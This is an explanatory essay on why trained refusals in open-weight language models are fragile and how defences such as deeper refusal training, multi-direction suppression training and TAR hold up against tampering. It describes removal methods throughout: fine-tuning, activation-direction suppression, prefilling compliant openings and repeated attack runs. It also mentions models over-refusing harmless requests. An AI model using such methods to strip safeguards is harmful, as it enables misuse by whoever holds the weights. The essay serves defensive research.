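# Refusal training versus capability limits: making a language model's safety behaviour survive tampering and quantisation

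## Gates, capability limits and the ways a safeguard can be lost

Safeguards in a language model are the measures that keep it from helping with dangerous tasks, such as making weapons or breaking into computer systems. Developers can leave the relevant knowledge in the model and restrict access to it, most often by training the model to decline harmful requests, or they can make sure the model has little or none of that knowledge. The difference matters a great deal for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and change, though it may not matter much for a model that a company keeps on its own servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it where no one is watching.

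### How a model learns, and when it learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection it came along, then adds up the results. If 2 and 3 arrive over connections with weights 0.5 and −0.1, the unit gets 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, and after some further arithmetic it passes a number on to the next layer. The numbers passed between units, called activations, change with every text the model processes, while the weights keep the values set in training.

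Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model is given text totalling trillions of words and pieces of words and predicts what comes next, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights when the prediction is wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) traces most of a model's core knowledge to this stage. In post-training, which is much shorter, developers show the model examples of good answers, or reward the answers they prefer, until it behaves like an assistant.

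Developers normally teach a model to refuse during post-training. A freshly pretrained model only continues text, so it has to learn to treat a message as a request before it can decline one. Developers also change their minds about what a model should refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so they cannot repeat pretraining each time. Refusal training is therefore a late and comparatively small adjustment to a model that has usually already learned the information it declines to give.

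### A gate and a capability limit

Suppose a bank trains its customer-service assistant to decline any question about chess. The underlying model was pretrained on thousands of annotated games and can still suggest an opening, so anyone who gets past the refusal gets the advice. The refusal is a gate because it withholds an ability the model still has. If a developer instead removed every page about chess from the training text before pretraining, the finished model would still answer questions about chess, but badly, because it never learned the game. It would have a capability limit, which is an absence or weakness of the ability in the model itself. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between "refusal-based" and "ignorance-based" safeguards.

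The two assistants can look alike from the outside, since neither gives good chess advice. The difference matters when someone tries to change them. A tinkerer only has to break the habit of refusing to open the bank's gate, but has to teach the other model chess, which takes material about the game and more training. That is the argument for capability limits, though experiments have to show how much teaching is really needed.

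A capability limit also affects people with legitimate uses. The bank can lift its refusal for a customer with a good reason to ask, but the model without chess is useless to every chess player, whatever their intentions. Legitimate and harmful uses overlap even more in dangerous subjects. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether developers can filter out knowledge that is useful to both attackers and defenders, as much of computer security is.

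Unlearning, in which developers try to remove knowledge from a model, is a borderline case. It creates a capability limit if the knowledge is gone from the weights, but only another gate if the knowledge is still there and the model merely fails to produce it.

### Gates inside the weights and gates outside them

A trained refusal is part of the weights, so every copy of the weights includes it. Other gates are separate software, such as the classifiers many companies run alongside their models to check each request or answer and block those that look dangerous. Users cannot bypass a classifier on the company's servers, because the company controls what happens to a message before and after the model processes it.

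Someone who has downloaded the weights makes those decisions alone. The model is then a file of numbers on a private computer. A program loads the file, feeds in text and does the multiplications. None of these steps depends on a filter, so the user can leave it out. Casper and colleagues rightly call this "trivial".

Besides losing the filter, the developer of an openly released model can no longer watch for abuse or trace it to its source, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The developer also cannot take the model back. OpenAI returned to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testing showed that an April 2025 update flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, but no one can do that to copies on other people's machines. For an open-weight model, then, the only safeguards that matter against a determined user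 are those in the weights, whether refusals or capability limits.

### Three ways to change a model

Hossain and colleagues define tampering as any modification of a model's weights or internal activations that undermines its safeguards, even by accident. The changes that matter here are fine-tuning, direct editing and quantisation.

Fine-tuning, the ordinary way to adapt a model, is further training on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can fine-tune it on examples chosen for that purpose, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models in circulation that were made this way. The hospital may also weaken its model's refusals unintentionally, since Tse and colleagues warn that even harmless, commonly used training data can have this effect. Models on company servers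 can also be affected, because some companies let customers fine-tune them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a case in which Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through such a service.

Direct editing does not use training examples. Researchers find the part of a model's activations associated with refusing, often a single "refusal direction", and then suppress it while the model runs or alter the weights so that it no longer arises. Deleting weights to make a model smaller, or merging the weights of two models, can also weaken a safeguard.

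Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model fits on a smaller machine. It changes nearly every weight, including whichever ones produce refusals, even though it seems the most harmless way to modify a model.

### Quantisation, worked by hand

A bit is a 0 or 1, so four bits can represent 2⁴ = 16 values. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. To store them at four bits, a program divides them into small groups, finds one scale for each group and replaces every weight with a whole number from −8 to 7. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) sets the scale to the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 8. For example, if the largest of four weights in absolute value is −0.80, the scale is 0.80 / 8 = 0.10.

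| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Whole number stored | Weight the model then uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.30 |
| −0.80 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.80 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 |

Rounding leaves the largest weight unchanged and reduces the smallest to zero. It also shrinks some differences between weights and enlarges others. In this group, 0.31 and 0.34 would both become 0.30, while 0.34 and 0.36, which are closer together, would become 0.30 and 0.40. Rounding can therefore erase a small adjustment from late in training or exaggerate it. Using fewer bits makes this worse, because each bit removed roughly doubles the step and quadruples the variance of the error (Kurt, 2026, *Which Quantization Should I Use?*).

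The saving in memory is large. Real groups are bigger than four; a common format uses 32 weights. They take 32 × 4 = 128 bits, and the shared scale takes another 16, which makes 144 bits for 32 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight. The documentation of llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, lists the same figure. For a model with eight billion weights:

- at 16 bits, 8 billion × 16 = 128 billion bits, which is 16 gigabytes (a byte is eight bits);
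- at 4.5 bits, 8 billion × 4.5 = 36 billion bits, which is 4.5 gigabytes.

The first needs an expensive graphics card or a well-equipped desktop, and the second fits on many laptops. Kurt measured nearly the same reduction on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, whose file shrank by 71 per cent, from about 16.1 gigabytes to about 4.7. The file was slightly larger than the ideal because the format keeps a few parts of the model at higher precision. The model's average over five standard tests, from school mathematics to following instructions, fell only from 69.5 to 68.0, but none of the tests measured whether it still refused harmful requests.

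Work on quantised models often refers to GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ. GGUF, according to Hugging Face's *GGUF* documentation, is a file format that stores a model's weights, usually quantised, together with the information a program needs to load them. AWQ is a rounding method that uses the activations on a sample of text to identify the one per cent or so of weights that matter most, then protects them by scaling them up before rounding. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds the weights in sequence, adjusting those not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far. A build is one quantised copy of a model, made with a particular method and number of bits. A popular model may have dozens of builds, many made by volunteers, and the model's developer may have tested none of them.

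### What "unremovable" can mean

Users can almost certainly remove any safeguard from an open-weight model, though a developer or research paper occasionally describes one as impossible to remove. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can at best make removal onerous. Tamper resistance is therefore measured by how many training steps (small adjustments of the weights), how much data and how much money removal takes, and by how much of the model's usefulness is lost with the safeguard.

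Removing a safeguard is currently cheap. Casper and colleagues find that dozens of training steps have consistently been enough to undo even the best fine-tuning and unlearning methods. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold out for several hundred steps. This gap is a good reason to trust a defence only after someone other than its inventor has attacked it. Even thousands of steps may take only a few minutes and cost tens of dollars. For larger models, *MAIAM* cites Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 for under $200 of computing.

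Removing a model's safeguards also takes only one person's effort, since, as Tse and colleagues note, that person can pass the stripped copy on to others. They see a higher barrier for the largest open-weight models, which take serious hardware and skill to fine-tune or even to run. Data might be another barrier, especially where the model lacks the knowledge and someone has to supply it, though Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

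Lost usefulness is the easiest of these costs to overlook, because a damaged model may stop refusing and also stop making sense. An earlier paper had reported that requests in Scots Gaelic got past the refusals of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, 43 per cent of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this and got answers that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They devised a score that gives no credit for such answers. A second language model reads each request and answer, notes whether the answer is a refusal (1) or not (0), and marks from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. With the two marks rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the StrongREJECT score is

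score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A non-refusing answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.625. Refusals and fluent nonsense both score 0. A grader that only searched for refusal phrases scored answers an average of 0.48 higher than human judges did, while StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 higher.

A low score can mean that the model refused or that it had nothing useful to offer, so a low score alone does not show whether the cause is a gate or a capability limit. Souly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that a moderately able model can answer and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. A high score therefore shows that the gate is open, but not that the model could help an expert with something truly dangerous.

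A fair test of tampering must also measure general ability. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped this rule and searched for the most harmful-looking result, Qwen3-8B's exam score fell from 59 to 18 per cent, which would make the model little help to an attacker. With the rule in force, the worst attack on each model still raised that model's StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 across the malicious attacks and scored 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data alone. Hossain and colleagues tested only refusal, not safeguards that rely on a model's ignorance.

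## How a trained refusal is stored in the weights

Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training changes little in a model. Since 2023, researchers have studied what it does change, first in tiny models and then in ordinary chat models. The earlier studies repeatedly found small changes that were easy to modify, but work from 2025 and 2026 complicates those findings. The newer work also suggests that some of the fragility comes from how developers train refusals, and that they could reduce it.

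### Old abilities under a thin wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning removes an ability or only covers it up, in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023). Nobody has a full list of what a large language model can do, so they used tiny models that they had trained to have specific abilities. One of these models could count how often a certain letter, say "a", occurs in a string. They fine-tuned it to count a different letter, say "b", using strings in which "b" always outnumbered "a" by the same amount. If that amount was 2, the model could learn to count "b", or it could keep counting "a" and add 2. Fine-tuning typically produced a shortcut of the second kind, and they call the added step a wrapper.

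The old ability remained underneath, and removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few steps on the original kind of data, could bring it back. The researchers saw the same pattern in small language models trained on simple children's stories, and warned that someone could accidentally remove a safety wrapper while fine-tuning a model for an unrelated job. Hossain and colleagues later measured a very similar effect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose refusals weakened after training on harmless data alone.

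None of the models in the 2023 experiments had learned to refuse anything, so applying the letter-counting results to the refusal of dangerous requests was an analogy. Later work on real chat models mostly supports it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites a study by Du and colleagues which found that post-training changes how a model represents refusal but leaves its representations of knowledge in place.

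### The first few words of a reply

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training acts mainly on the opening tokens of a reply. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96 per cent of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version gave harmful answers to 69 per cent of the same instructions, but only 2 per cent when the researchers began its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned in pretraining that a text that begins this way rarely goes on to comply, so refusal training had little to teach it beyond how to begin a reply.

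A little arithmetic shows why this is fragile. The probability of a harmful answer is

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Suppose refusal training cuts the chance that the model starts complying with a harmful request from 0.5 to 0.001, but leaves the chance that it then gives a harmful answer at 0.9. The overall chance of a harmful answer falls from 0.45 to 0.0009, and the model looks safe in any ordinary test. But if something makes the model start complying, the chance of a harmful answer is still 0.9.

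Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of chat models with those of their pretrained versions at each point in a harmful answer, and found large differences in the first few tokens and much smaller ones afterwards. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued it 42 per cent of the time, rising to 57 per cent when they supplied forty.

Refusal training mainly affects the start of a response because it rarely covers what to do after a harmful opening. People who write example refusals do not start with half a harmful answer and then refuse. A model trained by reward soon learns to open with a refusal every time, so it hardly ever produces the harmful openings that would incur a penalty.

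Fine-tuning undoes refusals quickly for a related reason. The training algorithm makes its largest corrections where a model's predictions are furthest off, and a refusing model's predictions are furthest off at the start of a harmful answer. Two steps of training on a small set of harmful answers raised the share of harmful replies from 1.5 to 22 per cent, and six steps raised it to 88 per cent.

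As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained the model on replies that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. When given five tokens of a harmful answer, the new model continued it only 2.8 per cent of the time, and its win rate in a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still weakened the model's refusals, although it did less damage in several cases. A separate method, which limits how much fine-tuning changes the opening tokens, worked much better, but it only helps a company that does the fine-tuning for its customers, because someone with a private copy of the weights has no reason to use it.

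Refusals can therefore be deeper than developers usually make them, and later experiments support this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, with a version that proceeds in stages. The staged version suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one between the 20th and the 100th token.

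### One direction in the activations

The activations at any one point in a model are a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which one can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded these points for harmful requests and for harmless ones, averaged each group, and took the difference:

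refusal direction = mean activations on harmful requests − mean activations on harmless requests

In a two-dimensional example, two harmful requests have activations (4, 5) and (6, 3), and two harmless ones have (1, 1) and (3, −1). The harmful mean is (5, 4), the harmless mean is (2, 0), and the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this difference by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0.8). A request's position along this direction is 0.6 times its first activation value plus 0.8 times its second.

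| Request | Activations | Position along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Harmful | (6, 3) | 6.0 |
| Harmless | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Harmless | (3, −1) | 1.0 |

The direction separates the two groups better than either number does alone. But harmful and harmless requests differ in many ways, so this doesn't prove that the direction has anything to do with refusing. To test that, Arditi and colleagues suppressed and strengthened the direction in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. They refused far fewer when the direction was suppressed, and they also refused harmless requests when it was strengthened. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

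Suppressing the direction had little effect on the models' other abilities. An edited Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 79.8 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, and 90.8 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 79.9 and 91.2 per cent before the edit. Only TruthfulQA, a test of misconceptions and conspiracy theories, showed a consistent drop across models. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a model of this size at under $5, a small fraction of what Lermen and colleagues had spent on fine-tuning. This is probably the best evidence for the wrapper account in chat models, because the abilities remain when the refusal is disabled.

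"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" presents its result as an existence proof and does not claim that the result holds for larger or proprietary models. It also leaves open what the direction represents, which might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

### Moving weights from one model to another

A direction in the activations does not show which weights produce it. In each layer of a modern language model, attention carries information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested which of these two parts is responsible for refusal by transplanting weights. They used two pairs of models with seven or eight billion weights each. The models in a pair share an architecture, but only one has had the safety training under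 study. They copied selected weights from that model into its partner and counted how many harmful requests the resulting hybrid refused. The safety-trained model refuses all of the requests they used and its partner answers them, so copying all the weights would make the partner refuse every one.

The MLP weights mattered most. In one pair, copying all of them produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals on three sets of 30 requests, while copying all the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. The MLP effect was at least 2.7 times as large in every comparison across both pairs. On a further 100 requests, tested with one pair, copying the MLP weights produced 61 refusals and copying the attention weights produced 8. Part of the gap may be due to the number of weights copied, since the MLPs in these models hold several times as many as attention does.

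Zong and colleagues then divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added one block at a time, always choosing the one that increased refusals the most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. On the 100 requests, refusals rose from 13 with one block to 64 with six, then fell to 61 with the seventh and last. Adding a block reduced refusals at some point in five of the six searches. The MLP weights also carried over unwanted caution. With the full set, the hybrid refused 33 of 100 harmless requests chosen to provoke needless refusals, and with six blocks it refused 23.

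Zong and colleagues' experiment does not establish that refusals are easy to remove because they are stored in one place, though they offer this as a plausible explanation. They only inserted safety-trained weights into a model without safety training, and never removed such weights from a safety-trained model. The weights that help to install a refusal may not be the ones it depends on afterwards. The best single block restored only 13 of 100 refusals, too few to suggest a single point of failure. MLP weights alone restored 61 and attention weights alone restored 8, so there were at least 31 refusals that neither set restored on its own.

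Other studies, listed by Nguyen and colleagues, trace refusal to 50 attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention), to 5 per cent of neurons, or to a single neuron. Nguyen and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the location depends on the model and on how it was trained, which may explain part of the disagreement. They trained three pretrained models to refuse, each in three ways. In Llama-3.1-8B, an attention head had the largest effect on refusal when the model had only imitated example replies. When the examples also included written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful, an MLP layer had the largest effect. After preference training, the effect was spread across the MLPs.

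A refusal can be removed without knowing which weights store it. Suppressing a direction changes the activations, whichever weights produce them, and fine-tuning can adjust all the weights at once. It is more useful for a defender to know whether refusal has a single point of failure than where it is stored.

### Several directions that fail together

The "single direction" reported in 2024 is one of many that control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five directions at right angles to one another, and any blend of the directions in a set also controlled refusal. Directions at right angles were not always independent, because suppressing one could weaken another in later layers. The researchers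 then searched for directions that could be suppressed without affecting one another and found several, though those found later tended to have less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, suppressing four or more of these together removed more refusals than suppressing the original direction.

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something they cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Typical pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Suppressing the safety direction removed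 most safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30 to 50 per cent of the requests that should be refused for other reasons.

Arditi and colleagues' finding that a single direction controls refusal was too simple as a description of the geometry, but it has held up in practice for safety. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) suppressed one direction in each of four chat models, and every model then gave harmful answers to about half of the requests or more. The additional directions did not work as backups, apparently because they failed along with the suppressed one.

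Detecting harm and refusing also appear to be separate. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and that a model could still represent a request as harmful after a trick prompt had suppressed the refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signal of harmfulness grows clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, although it shows up much less in the text itself than at special marker tokens. Developers who want sturdier refusals can therefore build on information the model already has but fails to act on.

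### Spreading refusal on purpose

Repetitive training data may be one reason why refusal collapses into so few directions. If every example refusal begins with the same word, every example pushes the activations the same way. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measures this with the stable rank, which indicates over how many directions a set of changes really spreads. For the opening tokens of the example refusals, it has a simple form:

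stable rank = 1 / (share of the most common opening)

If all refusals open with "I", the stable rank is 1/1 = 1. If 80 per cent do, it is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and four equally common openings give 1/0.25 = 4. Labunets trained versions of an open model with one billion weights to refuse harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings, and stopped training each version once it refused about 60 per cent of the questions. The more varied the openings, the more directions the refusals occupied and the fewer of them disappeared when Labunets suppressed one direction. This links the shallow refusals described by Qi and colleagues to the direction found by Arditi and colleagues. The result comes from a single model, and Labunets did not test what happens when an attacker suppresses several directions. Labunets does not expect varied openings to be a complete defence.

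Training on written reasoning also seems to spread refusal across more of a model's layers. In Nguyen and colleagues' Llama and Qwen models, it made the refusal signal build up gradually from layer to layer, while the other two methods produced a peak in the middle layers. But the reasoning-trained models gave harmful answers to adversarial prompts 37 to 45 per cent of the time, compared with 3 to 22 per cent for the preference-trained models. The preference-trained models, however, also refused about a third of a set of harmless requests that sound alarming.

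Nguyen and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods produces a refusal that is widely spread, leaves general ability intact and still allows small, targeted corrections. The last aim also conflicts with tamper resistance, because if a developer can adjust a refusal with a small edit, so can a stranger.

A more direct approach is to attack the refusal during training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which suppresses a model's refusal direction at random while training it to refuse anyway. Coalson and Hong go further with a method that finds a refusal direction, suppresses it, and trains the model until it refuses without that direction. The method then finds the new direction the model relies on, suppresses both, and trains again, for ten rounds in all. After training, they computed new refusal directions for each model in two ways and suppressed them one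 at a time. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers.

| Model | No extra training | DeepRefusal | Ten rounds of suppression and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 65.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 92.5 | 26.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemma2-2B | 92.0 | 11.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | 52.0 | 7.8 | 0.0 |

A comparison within Llama3-8B suggests that the backup directions are independent. When Coalson and Hong suppressed all ten directions found during training, harmful answers rose only from 0 to 1 per cent. They also trained a version by suppressing only the newest direction in each round, so the model could still use earlier ones to refuse. This version also developed several refusal directions, but suppressing them all raised harmful answers to 97 per cent. A model can evidently have many refusal directions but no redundancy if its training never requires it to refuse with the earlier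 ones suppressed.

Across five models, average accuracy on six standard tests of general ability fell by only about half a percentage point. However, the models answered fewer harmless requests that sounded alarming, about 80 per cent on average, down from about 92 per cent.

This protection was far from complete in Llama3-8B. One of the two freshly computed directions still led to harmful answers to 17 per cent of requests. When Coalson and Hong supplied the opening tokens of a compliant reply, the model gave harmful answers at least 83 per cent of the time, so spreading its refusal over many directions had not made it extend deeper into the reply. They designed the method to resist trick prompts, but someone who has the weights can keep training the model, which also defeated the deeper refusals of Qi and colleagues.

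## TAR: training a refusal to survive further training

A developer who expects strangers to fine-tune a model can simulate the attack before release and adjust the weights until the safeguard withstands it. The best-known method of this kind is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied it to two safeguards in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One was the ordinary refusal of harmful requests. The other, which takes up most of the paper, aimed to stop the model from using expert knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. The paper reported that TAR withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, when a few dozen usually undo a safeguard, but the claim failed under closer testing.

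### Rehearsing the attack

TAR is meant to withstand an attacker who has the weights and fine-tunes them on a limited budget. It is not meant to stop anyone who has the resources for a large fraction of the original pretraining, because that person could train an unprotected model instead.

The developer begins by installing an ordinary safeguard, which does not have to resist tampering. For refusal, this is standard refusal training. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model until texts on the subject produced activations that pointed in fixed random directions. Tamper-resistance training then repeats the following steps, 750 times for hazardous knowledge and 100 times for refusal:

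1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would, for 64 steps. This is the inner loop.
2. At several points along the way, measure how far the safeguard has weakened, and calculate what change to the copy's weights would strengthen it again.
3. Calculate what change to the original weights would best preserve the model's performance on ordinary text.
4. Apply both changes to the original weights, discard the copy and start again. Steps 2 to 4 make up the outer loop.

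Suppose a model has a single weight. Its safeguard works best when the weight is 0 and is gone when the weight reaches 4, and each step of an attack moves the weight halfway to 4. Ordinary safety training leaves the weight at 0, so one step of the attack takes it to 2. TAR trains the safeguard to work after the attack, so it lowers the weight to −4, from which one step leads to 0. However, the model's ordinary abilities may suffer at −4, in which case the change calculated in step 3 of TAR raises the weight, perhaps to −2, from which one attack step leads to 1. A longer attack can also still weaken the safeguard, because even from −4, a second step reaches 2 and a third reaches 3.

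In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and L_TR is a loss, a number that is high when the safeguard has failed. E takes the average over the simulated attacks. The two λs set the balance between tamper resistance and ordinary ability; for biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set them to 4 and 1. The term that preserves ability has two parts:

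L_retain(θ) = prediction error on ordinary text + ‖activations now − activations before‖²

The second part adds up the squared changes in the model's activations on ordinary text. If two activations were 3 and 1 and are now 2 and 3, the sum is (2 − 3)² + (3 − 1)² = 5. This penalises the model for processing ordinary text differently, even when its predictions are still right.

Changing the original weights also changes the course of the attack, but accounting for this exactly in step 2 is impractical for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It works out the best correction for the attacked copy and applies the same correction to the original.

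The choice of L_TR turned out to matter a great deal. An earlier method, designed for smaller models, tried to raise the attacker's own loss, which is the prediction error that the attacker's training reduces. In Tamirisa and colleagues' trials, this made the loss shoot up at the start of the simulated attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. For hazardous knowledge, they chose instead to maximise entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its predictions over the possible next tokens:

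entropy = −Σ p log p

If four tokens are possible and the model gives each a probability of 0.25, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39. If it gives one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17. TAR tries to keep the entropy high on hazardous texts, so that the model's predictions stay close to random even after someone has trained it on them. For refusal, L_TR is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

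### The original results

Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge in the three subjects without asking for dangerous details. Random guessing would get 25 per cent right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers reported in the final version of the paper (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025), which has the same title. LLMU, an earlier unlearning method, was the best of the four alternatives they tested in detail.

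| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | LLMU after attacks | Other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3, 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2, 56.5 |
| Computer security | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2, 60.7 |

After fine-tuning, models trained with TAR still scored near chance on hazardous knowledge, while models trained with LLMU lost most of their protection. TAR also lowered scores in the other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

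The after-attack figures are averages over 26 attacks in biology and 24 in each of the other subjects. The biology results varied widely. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left the model at 30 per cent or below, but six brought it above 50 per cent, and the most successful reached 68 per cent, almost as high as the model without any safeguard. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the six successes are more important than the eighteen failures in judging the protection.

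The refusal version did much worse. Across five fine-tuning attacks, trick prompts drew harmful answers from the TAR model an average of 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary Llama model. Even before the attacks, the TAR model scored lower on a graded conversation test, at 6.3 against 8.1. TAR's inventors never showed that it makes refusals durable, despite its reputation.

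Honest users could still adapt a TAR model to unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning the biology version on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent and its hazardous-biology score only from 28.1 to 30.1. But when an attack failed, the model usually lost its general knowledge too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this the attacker's problem, though they acknowledge that an honest user whose data happened to include restricted material would also end up with a poor model.

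### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The 2024 preprint says that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". Most of its 28 attacks ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. The published version's abstract says "hundreds" instead, and the standard attack lasts 500 steps.

Two mistakes caused the change. The ordinary text used in step 3 contained a good deal of the hazardous material that TAR was supposed to suppress, which left a weakness that could be exploited without fine-tuning. A bug also stopped the software that shuffled the training examples from varying their order as the researchers had instructed, so the test attacks used orders that had already appeared in TAR's rehearsals. After the bug was fixed, whether attacks of 1,000 steps succeeded depended on the order. Results were consistent for nearly all attacks of up to 500 steps, each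 of which Tamirisa and colleagues ran three times to check.

Even 500 steps is far more than the 64 in the rehearsals. In another experiment, Tamirisa and colleagues varied the rehearsals from 8 to 64 steps and found that longer ones delayed the attacker's progress for longer.

### Running the same attacks again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) revealed much of this in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They tested TAR's biology version and a similar defence, RepNoise, using only the general kind of attack that the inventors had claimed their defences could withstand.

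A later study ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, changing only the random order of the examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45 per cent. Those results fell within the range of the new runs, but the most successful run of each attack raised accuracy above 60 per cent.

An attacker can keep the best of several runs, so a defence that usually works may offer little protection. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

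1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, this is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. But the attacks lasted 1,000 steps, so these results refute the preprint's claim and do not settle the more modest one in the published paper.

Other findings do not depend on the number of steps. Qi and colleagues confirmed that TAR fails against LoRA, a very common form of fine-tuning that needs little compute. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Tamirisa and colleagues had already reported this failure, but only two of their 28 attacks used LoRA, while 20 were variations on a single approach. LoRA was the attack that worked best, yet it counted for little in their average.

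Qi and colleagues also examined why TAR resisted some attacks. In those cases, the attacker's loss jumped during the first few training steps because the TAR model caused enormous corrections that apparently wrecked it. Tamirisa and colleagues had disliked much the same behaviour in the earlier method. When Qi and colleagues kept the early part of the training stable, the loss fell smoothly and the attack recovered most of the knowledge every time. Part of TAR's protection therefore came from an instability that a competent attacker would try to fix anyway.

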